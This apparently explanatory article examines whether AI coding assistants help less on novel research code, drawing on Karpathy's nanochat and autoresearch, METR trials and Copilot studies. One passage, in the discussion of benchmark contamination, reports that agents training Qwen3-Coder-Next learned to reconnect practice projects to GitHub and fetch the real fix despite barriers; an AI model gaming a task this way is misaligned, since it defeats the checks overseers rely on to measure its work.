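# Does AI coding assistance help less on novel research code than on routine software?

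## What counts as novel code, and how help from AI is measured

AI coding assistants use a language model to help people write software. The first widely used ones, from 2022, completed the line a programmer was typing. Today's include coding agents, which plan a change, edit the files, run the code and correct their own mistakes over many steps. Many researchers think these tools are strong on routine software and weak on novel code. Routine software is code of a kind that people have written many times before, such as web services, tests and code that moves data around. Novel code carries out an idea or design with few or no close precedents in public code. This view became well known in 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents had been of little use on his nanochat project. It matters for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development, because that would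 require help with research code, which people write to try out or apply a method in research. Some research code is novel, and much of it is routine.

### How a model learns to code

The way these models learn gives the opinion some support. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of existing code. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, much of that code came from GitHub, the site that hosts most public code. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes code in 370 programming languages, including about 600 billion tokens (word fragments) of whole projects. The model then practises on repair jobs. The team made about 800,000 of these by inserting bugs into working projects, and kept a bug only if the project's own tests failed with it and passed again without it. The model attempts a job, the tests run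 automatically, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a pass.

Both stages favour familiar kinds of code, because public code contains many login pages but few new training methods, and this kind of practice needs a working project with tests. It is less clear how much they favour it. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), training raised an agent's success on repair tasks by about 11 points both in repositories used for training (from 33.3% to 44.4%) and in repositories that were not (from 28.9% to 40.0%). The agent still did about four points better in the familiar repositories, but that could be chance, since the unfamiliar group had only 90 tasks. So practice carries over to other projects of the same general sort, though working in an unfamiliar repository is very different from implementing an unfamiliar idea.

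### Five meanings of "novel"

"Novel" can refer to at least five different properties of code. Most people would rank these three jobs from routine to novel in this order: adding a login page to a company's website, implementing a published variant of attention (the part of a language model that lets each word draw on the other words in the text), and inventing a new optimiser (the rule by which training adjusts a model's internal numbers). Not all of the properties produce that ranking.

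**Few precedents in public code.** *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) came close to isolating this kind of novelty by giving six coding agents short standard problems, such as sorting integers, to solve in four deliberately strange programming languages. The six agents scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real bug reports in popular Python projects. In the strange languages, their scores ranged from 11% to 99.7%, so scarce precedent hurt some agents far more than others.

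The two strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that generated the code, then ran the result and fixed what broke. When the researchers forbade this, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Models have less trouble with less exotic languages. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), four models averaged 79% in Python and Java, and still passed more than half the tasks in 49 of 60 combinations of model, test and less popular language. We can't conclude much about research code from either result, because only the language was rare. The problems were ordinary, whereas a new research method may have no familiar version for a model to fall back on.

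**An original idea.** Having an idea and coding it are separate jobs. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at a public contest to train a small language model faster and sorted the improvements by where each idea came from. Contestants invented the Muon optimiser during the contest, adapted a pattern of connections from an older kind of network, and imported FlashAttention 3, a ready-made library. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on the contest and found them very good at searching over optimisers and settings but poor at coming up with new ideas. That last skill is close to research taste, the ability to choose which ideas and experiments are worth trying.

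**A vague goal.** Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the AI company's staff progress from tasks that someone else has specified (fixing a broken export button) to goals without a method (finding out why the network slows under load) and then to choosing the problem (deciding what the team should build next quarter). The attention variant belongs near the bottom of that scale and the optimiser well above it. Plenty of ordinary commercial software also starts from a vague goal.

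**Results that are slow or costly to check.** A coding agent works by trying something and checking the result. Checking whether a login page works takes seconds. With the attention variant, a programmer can test in minutes whether the code matches the formula, but needs a training run to learn whether it improves the model. A new optimiser can only be judged by a training run, and most candidates fail. According to the technology news site The Decoder, two of the most active contributors to the speed contest told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. Where checking is quick, agents can do very well on research code. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes fixed correctness checks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled person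 reaches 4 times in four to eight hours. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison with a person is more informative than the multiple itself.

**A codebase full of unwritten conventions.** These conventions depend more on the codebase than on the task. METR (2026) had four maintainers of well-known open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, and found that they would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. That estimate adjusts for the maintainers' general strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had in fact adopted. Routine work can therefore be harder than novel work. For example, a login page in a fifteen-year-old codebase may have to follow many more local conventions than a new optimiser that fits in one short file.

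| | Login page | Published attention variant | New optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedents in public code | Thousands | A few, or only the paper | Many optimisers, none with this rule |
| Original idea | None needed | Somebody else's | The whole job |
| Goal | Clear | Clear, apart from details the paper omits | Open |
| Time to check | Seconds or minutes | Minutes for the code, a training run for the benefit | Repeated training runs |
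| Unwritten conventions | Many in an old product | Many in a large training codebase | Often few |

Each property predicts a different pattern. If the obstacle is a lack of precedents, AI help should recover once somebody supplies examples. Sharma and colleagues saw this when a small library of helper code, with no solved problems in it, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's Brainfuck solutions from 12 to 64, while written advice left it at 12. The weakest of the three agents they tried gained almost nothing from either. If the obstacle is original ideas, an assistant should be about as fast on a new method as on an old one once a person has written the method down. If it is a vague goal, a clearer specification should fix it. If it is slow checks, AI should help less even with well-known methods wherever a run takes a week. And if it is conventions, an agent should do better on new research code in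 an empty folder than on a small routine change to an old product, contrary to common opinion.

### Code share, speed uplift and value uplift

Code share is the fraction of new code that AI wrote, and it depends a good deal on what one counts. Google's older measure of autocomplete divided the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by all the characters they accepted or typed, excluding pasted text. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) estimated that AI was writing roughly half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code, but probably closer to 90% of all code that was even slightly useful, including scripts run only once.

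AI can write a high share of the code even when the gain in output is small. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day of code that mattered. With an assistant, the programmer produces 120 such lines, of which the AI writes 80. The AI also writes 280 lines of dashboards and one-off scripts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The AI has then written 360 of the day's 400 lines, a code share of 90%. The total volume of code has quadrupled, but the amount of code that mattered has grown by only a fifth. If a line of the extra code is worth a tenth of an ordinary line, the day's code is worth 120 + 28 = 148 old lines, a gain of 48%. The 40 lines that the programmer still types may well be the novel ones, but it is impossible to tell from the code share alone.

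The one-tenth is an assumption, but it falls within the 5% to 20% range that Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considers for such "barely useful" code. As an example of what colleagues now build, Kwa mentions a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI code may also be wordier. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

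Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that developers who adopted interactive coding agents wrote 741% more lines of code, submitted 65% more pull requests (proposed changes for others to review) and published 20% more releases. For an earlier generation of tools, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated that American programmers' AI use at the end of 2024, about 30% by its measure, accounted for only a 2.4% increase in commits (saved batches of changes to a project).

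Speed uplift is how many times longer the same tasks would take without AI. Value uplift is how many times more useful work a person produces with AI, allowing for changes in which tasks they choose. METR (2026) explains the difference with an engineer who spends four hours of an eight-hour day on four documents and four hours on four pull requests. AI then halves the time per pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still divides the day equally, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests. That would take 12 hours without AI, so speed uplift on the new set of tasks is 12/8 = 1.5. The original tasks now take six hours instead of eight, so speed uplift on that set is 8/6 = 1.33. Value uplift falls between these two figures if the engineer allocates time sensibly. For example, if value is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41.

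The gap between the three figures widens as AI gets better at some tasks and not others. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one with AI, the figures become 1.67 for the old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for the new tasks. METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for things people do only because AI has made them quick. METR's early-2026 survey of 349 technical workers gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic's speed uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even though the website matters little. The survey's median answers were 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the wording.

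Speed uplift is more convenient for comparing kinds of code because researchers can measure it separately for each task. Forecasts require a measure closer to value uplift, and they also have to account for the part of research that doesn't involve coding.

### What trials, records, benchmarks and surveys can show

In a **randomised trial** like METR's, people do real tasks, and researchers randomly choose the tasks on which they may use AI. The two groups of tasks then differ only by chance and in whether AI was allowed. To learn whether AI helps less on novel code, researchers would have to label each task's novelty before this assignment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* used developers' advance predictions in the same way, and reports a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

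The main weakness now is selection bias, which arises when the people or tasks measured differ from those left out. METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers in its trial had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If those tasks were mostly routine, which seems likely, the trial understates how much AI helps with routine code and makes the gap between routine and novel code look smaller than it is.

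**Company and repository records** cover far more people, doing their real work. Researchers can use them to compare uplift across types of project and to follow a change from the first line to the release. But nobody assigned the tools at random, and a keen programmer may adopt an agent just when a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers, matched each adopter to a similarly active developer one year earlier, and repeated the analysis on non-AI tools as a check. These steps address much of the problem for the average effect but less of it for novelty, because commit logs don't show which commits contained a new idea, and people choose which work to give to the AI. METR (2026) met the same difficulty with transcripts of seven of its own staff. The estimated time saving ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they did with an agent, and METR treated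 these figures as a soft upper limit on the true uplift.

A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It gives the tightest control over novelty because its designers can choose an unusual programming language or a method published last week. The main risk is contamination, which occurs when a test's answers, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data or search results. Contamination can be hard to prevent. During the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next, agents learned to reconnect a practice project to GitHub and fetch the real fix, even after the Qwen Team had removed the obvious ways to reach it.

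OpenAI notes that in tasks taken from open-source projects, the description, the accepted code and the tests do not always match, so a strict test can fail a sound solution. Automatic scoring also tends to leave out tasks whose goals are vague or whose results are slow to check, which are two of the five things that "novel" might mean. And benchmarks usually measure what an agent does alone, not how much time it saves a person.

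A **survey** costs little and covers work that the other methods miss, including the vague and slow parts of research, but people are poor judges of their own time. In its early-2025 trial, METR found that developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. A survey could still show which kind of code AI speeds up more if that error were the same for all code, but there is no good reason to assume it is.

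### A version of the claim that evidence could refute

The claim that AI is bad at novel code can be tested if it is restated in terms of speed uplift, which is the time a task takes by hand divided by the time it takes with AI. The testable claim is that the same person with the same assistant gets a lower uplift on novel code than on routine code that would take as long by hand. Someone must sort the tasks into novel and routine beforehand. If AI cuts a six-hour routine job to two hours and a six-hour novel job to four, the uplifts are 3 and 1.5, and the claim holds. If both jobs drop to two hours, it fails. A stronger version of the claim is that uplift on novel code is 1 or below, meaning the assistant saves no time or wastes it.

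A lower success rate on novel tasks would not by itself show that AI helps less with them. Suppose an agent finishes 19 of 20 jobs that take ten minutes by hand and 4 of 10 that take a week. Not counting time spent checking its work, it has saved about three hours on the short jobs and 160 on the long ones, although the proportion of time saved is much higher on the short jobs. Novel tasks are often longer, so the comparison has to be between novel and routine tasks that take the same time by hand.

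If a study finds that AI helps less on novel code, the cause of that gap needs a separate test. If the gap closes when the routine and novel tasks are in the same codebase and take equally long to check, then it came from the codebase's conventions or slow feedback rather than a lack of precedents. Studies also need to name the assistant, because when six agents sold at the same time were given the same problems in languages mostly unfamiliar to them, the share they solved ranged from a ninth to nearly all.

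## Karpathy's nanochat project: where the claim became well known

Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later ran Tesla's AI work, released nanochat in October 2025. It is a compact codebase that trains a small chat model from start to finish, then tests the model and puts it on a web page resembling ChatGPT. Anyone with about $100 and a single server of GPUs (the chips that do the training arithmetic) can run the whole process, according to *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* (Goldman, 2025). Karpathy built it for his education company, Eureka Labs, so people had to be able to read the code and learn from it.

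The code came to about 8,000 lines and took Karpathy a little over a month. He tried two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and wrote on X that they had been "net unhelpful". He explained why soon afterwards in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Taken literally, "net unhelpful" means a speed uplift of 1 or less, which is the strong version of the claim.

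### The complaints

The most specific complaint was about the code that lets eight GPUs train one model together. Each GPU reads different text and calculates its own corrections to the model's internal numbers, and the GPUs must combine these corrections before updating the model. PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has a standard wrapper for this called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy had instead written his own routine inside the optimiser's update step, but the agents kept trying to add the wrapper.

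The agents had seen the usual solution so often that they misread code that departed from it, so a lack of precedents seems a poor explanation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes running into the same habit in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He finds the agents' first guess reasonable, since almost nobody writes their own version of that wrapper, but faults them for sticking to the guess after being told otherwise. A programmer at a bank that had replaced a standard component with a home-made one could have the same problem, so of the five senses of "novel", this case best fits unwritten conventions.

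The agents also went against the codebase's conventions by adding try-catch statements, which handle errors so that the program can keep running. This is sensible in a service with paying customers, but Karpathy had deliberately built certain assumptions into nanochat, so the extra checks only made the code longer and harder to follow.

Several times the agents called deprecated functions, meaning ones that a library's makers plan to retire. Public code probably contains far more examples of these old functions than of their replacements. The mistake therefore has little to do with novelty in any sense, and can occur as easily in code for a login page as in a training script.

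Karpathy's last complaint was that agents took too much effort to instruct. He had to type out what he wanted in English, which took longer than doing it himself with autocomplete, where he could go to the right place in the file, type a few letters and accept the rest. Of the five senses, this is closest to the vague goal, although Karpathy knew what he wanted and only his request was vague.

Karpathy told Patel that he had known in advance how to build such a system, and that the work was the mechanical task of making it clean enough for others to learn from. None of the complaints was about original ideas or slow training runs.

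### What helped

Autocomplete suited Karpathy best. It was right most of the time, and he stayed in charge of the design. He considered the code that produces nanochat's summary report boilerplate and not critical, and he let agents write part of it. He also got useful answers from GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest model, by pasting in the entire codebase and waiting up to 20 minutes.

The most interesting success was the tokenizer, which cuts text into the fragments a model reads. Karpathy had a working version in Python and wanted a faster one in Rust, a language he was fairly new to. Agents helped a good deal. He pointed to the large amount of public Rust code, but he also had a Python version that he fully understood and tests to run against the new one. The task therefore had many precedents, an exact goal and a quick check, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

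### "Code that has never been written before"

Karpathy concluded from this that the models were "not very good at code that has never been written before". He argued that building new AI models consists of writing such code, so AI would not speed up its own development as abruptly as some forecasts assume. He described self-improvement as the continuation of a gradual process to which compilers, search engines and autocomplete had all contributed.

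Patel objected that the techniques in nanochat were already in papers, and perhaps in public repositories. He asked why a model should struggle to add something like RoPE, a published way of giving a language model the position of each word in a text. Karpathy replied that the models had learned about such techniques but could not work out how to fit them into his repository, with its style and custom parts.

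That reply gives up much of the original claim. If the trouble lies in fitting a known technique into an unusual codebase, then the code was new in its arrangement rather than its ideas. Karpathy's own documentation supports Patel here. In *nanochat*, Karpathy (2025) acknowledges borrowing many ideas and some of the implementation from modded-nanoGPT, the public codebase of the contest to train a small language model faster. Giving an agent a written list of the project's conventions, or an empty folder to work in, would test this reading, but Karpathy didn't describe trying either.

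Nanochat is also weak evidence that AI self-improvement will be slow, because plenty of the code in an AI laboratory is more like the report generator than the gradient routine. Mowshowitz accepts the episode as some evidence for longer timelines, but he thinks it is wrong to expect the next ten years of AI to look like the last ten when AI is already speeding up the work.

### How much one expert's account can settle

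Karpathy's account is good evidence that this kind of failure happened with the agents of autumn 2025. It is specific, it comes from someone who can tell good training code from bad, and Mowshowitz had seen the same thing. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because Karpathy did not time any tasks with and without an agent, and METR's early-2025 trial showed that experienced developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

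His skill also distorts the comparison, because speed uplift depends on how fast a person works by hand, and few people write training code as quickly as Karpathy. Suppose a piece of training code and a piece of Rust each take two hours with an agent, including his corrections. If he could write the training code by hand in two hours and the Rust in six, the agent makes him three times as fast on the Rust and no faster on the training code, although it did equally well on both. A Rust expert who was new to machine learning might report the opposite pattern from the same agent.

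Karpathy's standards were also high. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern. Willison agreed that no such agent existed, but thought that coding agents which run tools in a loop were already very good. Mowshowitz suspected that Karpathy had an unusually high bar for acceptable code and problems that were unusually poorly suited to AI assistance. The high bar is reasonable for teaching code, but somebody who only needed a working training script might have kept much of what Karpathy threw away.

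### The turn in December 2025

Within weeks of the interview, Karpathy was stressing a different explanation. In a post that Willison (2025) quoted in November, he named verifiability as the best predictor of what AI would do well. A model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each one. On this account, it matters less whether anybody has written the code before. AI should be well suited to new code that has a fast, reliable test, but not to familiar code that only a person with taste can judge. The tokenizer fits this theory, and so does the complaint about clutter, since no automatic test measures whether code is pleasant to learn from.

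Karpathy's working habits then changed quickly. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that, in a March 2026 podcast interview, he said he had written about 80% of his code himself and left 20% to agents until December, when the proportions reversed. He said he had probably not typed a line of code since. According to Garry's List, he was already describing a way of working in February in which programmers direct agents 99% of the time instead of writing code directly.

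These figures measure the share of his code that agents wrote, not how much faster he worked, and they cover everything he built, including an agent that runs the lights and heating in his house. But they are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, because an expert who found agents a net loss would have no reason to let them do all his typing. If Karpathy's statement is literally true, agents also typed the changes he made to nanochat itself in early February, such as a switch to less precise but faster arithmetic. He still seems to have made the decisions. For instance, he describes finding through experiments that larger models train better with larger batches of text.

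It is less clear why the change came so fast. The most likely reason is that the agents improved, though he may also have learned to use them better, or relaxed his standards for code that nobody was going to study. He had no job at an AI laboratory to protect when he gave these interviews. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he later joined Anthropic, in May 2026, to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

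### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a small program in which an agent tries to improve nanochat's training without help. It has three main files (Karpathy, 2026). The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second holds the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions that a person writes in plain English.

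The agent edits the second file, trains a small model for exactly five minutes and checks a single metric, validation bits per byte. This measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. The agent keeps the change if the number improves and discards it otherwise. It then repeats the process, running about 12 experiments an hour.

This design avoids most of the problems from October. The training code is only about 630 lines long, so it has few conventions to violate. The goal is to lower a single number, which takes five minutes to check, and a messy edit that lowers it counts as a success. Karpathy's change of mind therefore partly reflects the different task, and autoresearch can't show whether agents had become better at writing code in his style.

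The best-known run lasted two days. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied them to a model with twice as many layers as the one the agent had worked on. nanochat's public *Leaderboard* tracks how long the project's code takes to train a model as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. After the changes, that time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a cut of 11%.

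The blogger adlrocha cautions in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next, and that hundreds of experiments scored on the same validation text will produce some flukes. But there is strong evidence that the 11%, at least, was not a fluke. The leaderboard uses a separate set of 22 tests, on which seven identical runs of the old code had scored between 0.251 and 0.268. Five runs of the new code averaged 0.269, above the best of those seven, after a shorter training time.

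For comparison, two improvements Karpathy made in February cut the time by 4% and 5%. Switching to a training dataset that a contributor suggested cut it by 27%, after Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. The agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made that switch, because the dataset is specified in the file it may not edit.

Karpathy wrote that every leading laboratory would do this, and that agents could work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. He granted that the laboratories' far larger codebases would make it more complex, but called the remaining work "just engineering". Kahn points out that the agent was improving a much smaller model, not itself. Karpathy expected the next step to be many agents working together. By June 2026 the company Recursive had a system that pursues many lines of research at once. Recursive's *First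 Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results with this system on three benchmarks, one of which involves training a language model on a fixed budget.

### Were the gains new ideas or tuning?

The agent's changes in the two-day run were mostly tuning and repair, and none required a new method. The agent found that Karpathy had chosen poor values for two settings of AdamW, one of nanochat's optimisers. He had also not tuned the schedule for weight decay, which keeps the model's weights small, and had applied no such limit to one group of weights. The help was useful, since Karpathy is an expert and had missed all of these problems despite going over the code many times.

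Some critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML, a family of older techniques that search automatically for good settings and designs. He answered that the older methods were far weaker because a language model can write any code it likes, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The researchers extracted 14 settings from the autoresearch code and gave nine search methods three runs each, with 24 hours of GPU time per run. Eight methods could only adjust those settings, and in the ninth, a language model could rewrite the training code. The researchers also repeated some runs with stronger language models.

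| Method | What it could change | Average best score (lower is better) | Gain over the starting score of about 0.991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized language model | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.001 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the training code | 0.9814 | 0.010 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 | 0.014 |
| TPE, a classical statistical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.014 |
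| Claude Opus 4.6 combined with a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.017 |

TPE tracks which settings have gone with good and bad results, and tries more like the good ones. It cannot read a paper or write code, yet it did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which could edit the whole training file. The difference between them was 0.0002, about a tenth of the variation between repeated runs of either method, though Ferreira and colleagues conclude that Opus fell slightly short. So tuning the settings alone could produce gains of this size. Opus was at one disadvantage, because people had chosen a sensible range for each of the 14 settings beforehand, which helped only the methods confined to those settings. The best result came from a combination in which a language model could overrule a classical method on 30% of the trials.

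Karpathy has said that the agent falls back on something like tuning when its instructions are general. For a second round he told it to look for inspiration in modded-nanoGPT, and the training time dropped again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This time some of the gain came from new code. The agent added a "smear gate", which mixes a little of the previous token into each token, and "backout", a connection that lets the model subtract some of its earlier processing near the end. Both were new to nanochat, but people had invented them. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists both among the improvements that contestants had already made to modded-nanoGPT. When Prime Intellect ran agents on that contest, it found that they also needed new human records to keep improving.

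Still, the second round is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's October claim. He had told Patel that models could not fit published techniques into his repository, but five months later an agent did so, with a measurable gain.

Agents can also find old ideas that the person in charge doesn't know. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher describes leaving Claude overnight to improve a sparse autoencoder, a tool for picking out the separate concepts inside a language model. The tool's accuracy score rose from 0.88 to 0.95 by morning, and to 0.97 within another day with occasional human input. Claude found an algorithm the researcher had never heard of in a 2010 paper, built it into the autoencoder and adapted it to the tool's layered design, which raised the score by a few percentage points. This went beyond tuning and probably produced code with few close precedents,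 although the central idea was old.

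## Randomised trials with software developers

Karpathy is only one expert, and he did not time his work. Randomised trials have timed more than a hundred programmers and counted the output of thousands more. Nearly all of the work in these trials was routine, so they show how much the benefit of AI varies even when the work is not novel.

### A web server and three companies

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers in mid-2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave 45 of them, chosen at random, GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. The server only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, not handle real network traffic. The programmers could see the 12 tests it had to pass, and they earned more if they finished sooner. Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took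 161 minutes on average without Copilot and 71 minutes with it, which is 56% less time, or 2.3 times the speed. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in time ran from 21% to 89%.

Few tasks would suit the tool better. Public code contains many web servers, the goal was exact, and tests quickly showed whether the code worked. The programmers also started from a nearly empty project, so they had no conventions to learn. The job advertisement described the task as routine.

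Later trials measured developers' ordinary work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. Between 2022 and 2023, each company offered Copilot to a random group of developers before the rest. Developers who took it up completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the electronics manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero.

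These figures are for developers who used the tool, and many who had access didn't use it. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers with access produced about 4% more pull requests than those without. Access raised the share using Copilot by about 18 percentage points on average over that period, so the gain per user was about 22% (4% divided by 0.18). Dividing by 0.18 increases the uncertainty in the same proportion, which is why the estimate is imprecise even though the trial was large.

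The trials measured different things, so the drop from 56% to 26% does not show that AI helps less with real code. Peng and colleagues timed a single coding task, whereas developers at a company also spend time on other work. A plausible assumption is that coding takes up 37 of the 100 hours behind a batch of pull requests. Cutting those 37 hours by 56% leaves about 16, so the batch takes 79 hours instead of 100, and a developer can finish 26% more in the same time.

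Newer employees at Microsoft seemed to gain more than longer-serving ones, with 39% more pull requests compared with 13% more. That difference could be due to chance, but Peng and colleagues also found signs of larger gains among less experienced programmers.

### METR's trial of early 2025

METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), involved much more experienced developers and newer tools. The 16 developers came from established open-source projects such as scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code.

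Each developer listed real jobs the project needed, typically bug reports and feature requests, and split up any that would take much more than two hours. After they predicted how long each job would take with and without AI, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

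The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a speed uplift of 0.84, where 1 means no change.

A simple comparison of average times would give a slowdown of 34%. By chance, though, the jobs in the AI group were somewhat harder: the developers had predicted that these would take 116 minutes by hand, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

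log(actual time) = a + b × AI + d × log(predicted time without AI)

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The number b captures the difference between jobs with the same predicted time. It came out at about 0.17, and e^0.17 is about 1.19, hence the 19%.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced this figure from METR's public data and found a 24% increase in total hours. Lijo also calculated that AI saved time on between 3% and 82% of the jobs. The range is so wide because nobody did the same job both with and without AI. Suppose five jobs take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours by hand, and five similar ones take 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours with AI. AI may have added an hour to every job, or it may have saved an hour on three of them (cutting 3 to 2, 4 to 3 and 5 to 4) and added four hours to each of the other two (raising 1 to 5 and 2 to 6). The averages are the same in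 both cases, so AI could have saved time on most jobs even if the average time rose.

METR's result differs from the web server result partly because the two trials timed different amounts of work. Peng and colleagues stopped timing when the code passed its tests, whereas METR also counted the time developers spent satisfying a reviewer. Lijo argues that a figure for time saved means little unless we also know how many errors got through. METR's measure is more complete by that standard, because its developers worked on projects with strict review.

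### Felt speed and measured speed

Before they started, the developers in METR's trial predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

Unlike METR's developers, Peng and colleagues' freelancers underestimated the effect of AI on their speed. They estimated that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, but they worked about 2.3 times as fast with it. METR's developers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, when they actually worked 0.84 times as fast. The two groups' estimates were similar, but the measured speed ratio was nearly three times as high for the freelancers.

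*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the difference between the two trials to task complexity, since tools can exceed expectations on small, well-defined tasks. The trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. But they show that the error in people's estimates of how much AI helps varies greatly between kinds of work, which is the problem with using surveys to compare routine and novel code.

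METR's developers were wrong about how much time AI would save them, but they were much better at ranking their jobs by how much it would help. AI did not slow them down on the third of jobs where they had predicted the largest time savings (33% or more), and the slowdown grew steadily as the predicted saving shrank.

### Why experts slowed down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, none of which involves original ideas. Developers overestimated AI and so probably used it when they shouldn't have. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The tools performed worse because the projects were large and complex. They were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code.

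The last of the five causes was unwritten knowledge. One developer said that a line of code might have to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, and that it was very hard to give a model this sort of context. Another compared AI to a new contributor who doesn't know where in the project to make a change.

Some of the evidence on familiarity comes from the second half of the study, when developers rated each task before it was randomised. They rated their experience with that type of task from 1 (never done it) to 5 (expert), and how much they would need to consult documentation or other outside resources. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks that needed few outside resources. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence and warn that the trial was too small to show much about subgroups.

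The developers' comments fit the same pattern. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as saving a change) for the first time, and estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that an agent had no chance of beating the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. As with Karpathy, AI can save less time when the expert already works quickly.

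Lack of practice with the tools seems a less likely cause. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who had not. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience appeared to work about 25% faster with AI, but a second later reported having had over 100 hours, and the combined estimate for the two was roughly zero.

Most of these jobs were ordinary maintenance. One involved a function that split text into sentences but treated each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. At least 40 of the 246 jobs were in machine-learning libraries, including ten in gpt-neox, a codebase for training large language models, but fixing a bug in such a library needn't involve a new method. The better explanation for the slowdown is that experts were working on code they already knew, in projects with many unwritten rules, since so little of the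 work was original.

Karpathy could have found agents "net unhelpful" even if nothing in nanochat had been new. Like METR's developers, who got an uplift below 1 on routine work, he was an expert working on his own code, and the agents kept breaking its conventions. The comparison isn't exact, because nanochat was far smaller than METR's projects.

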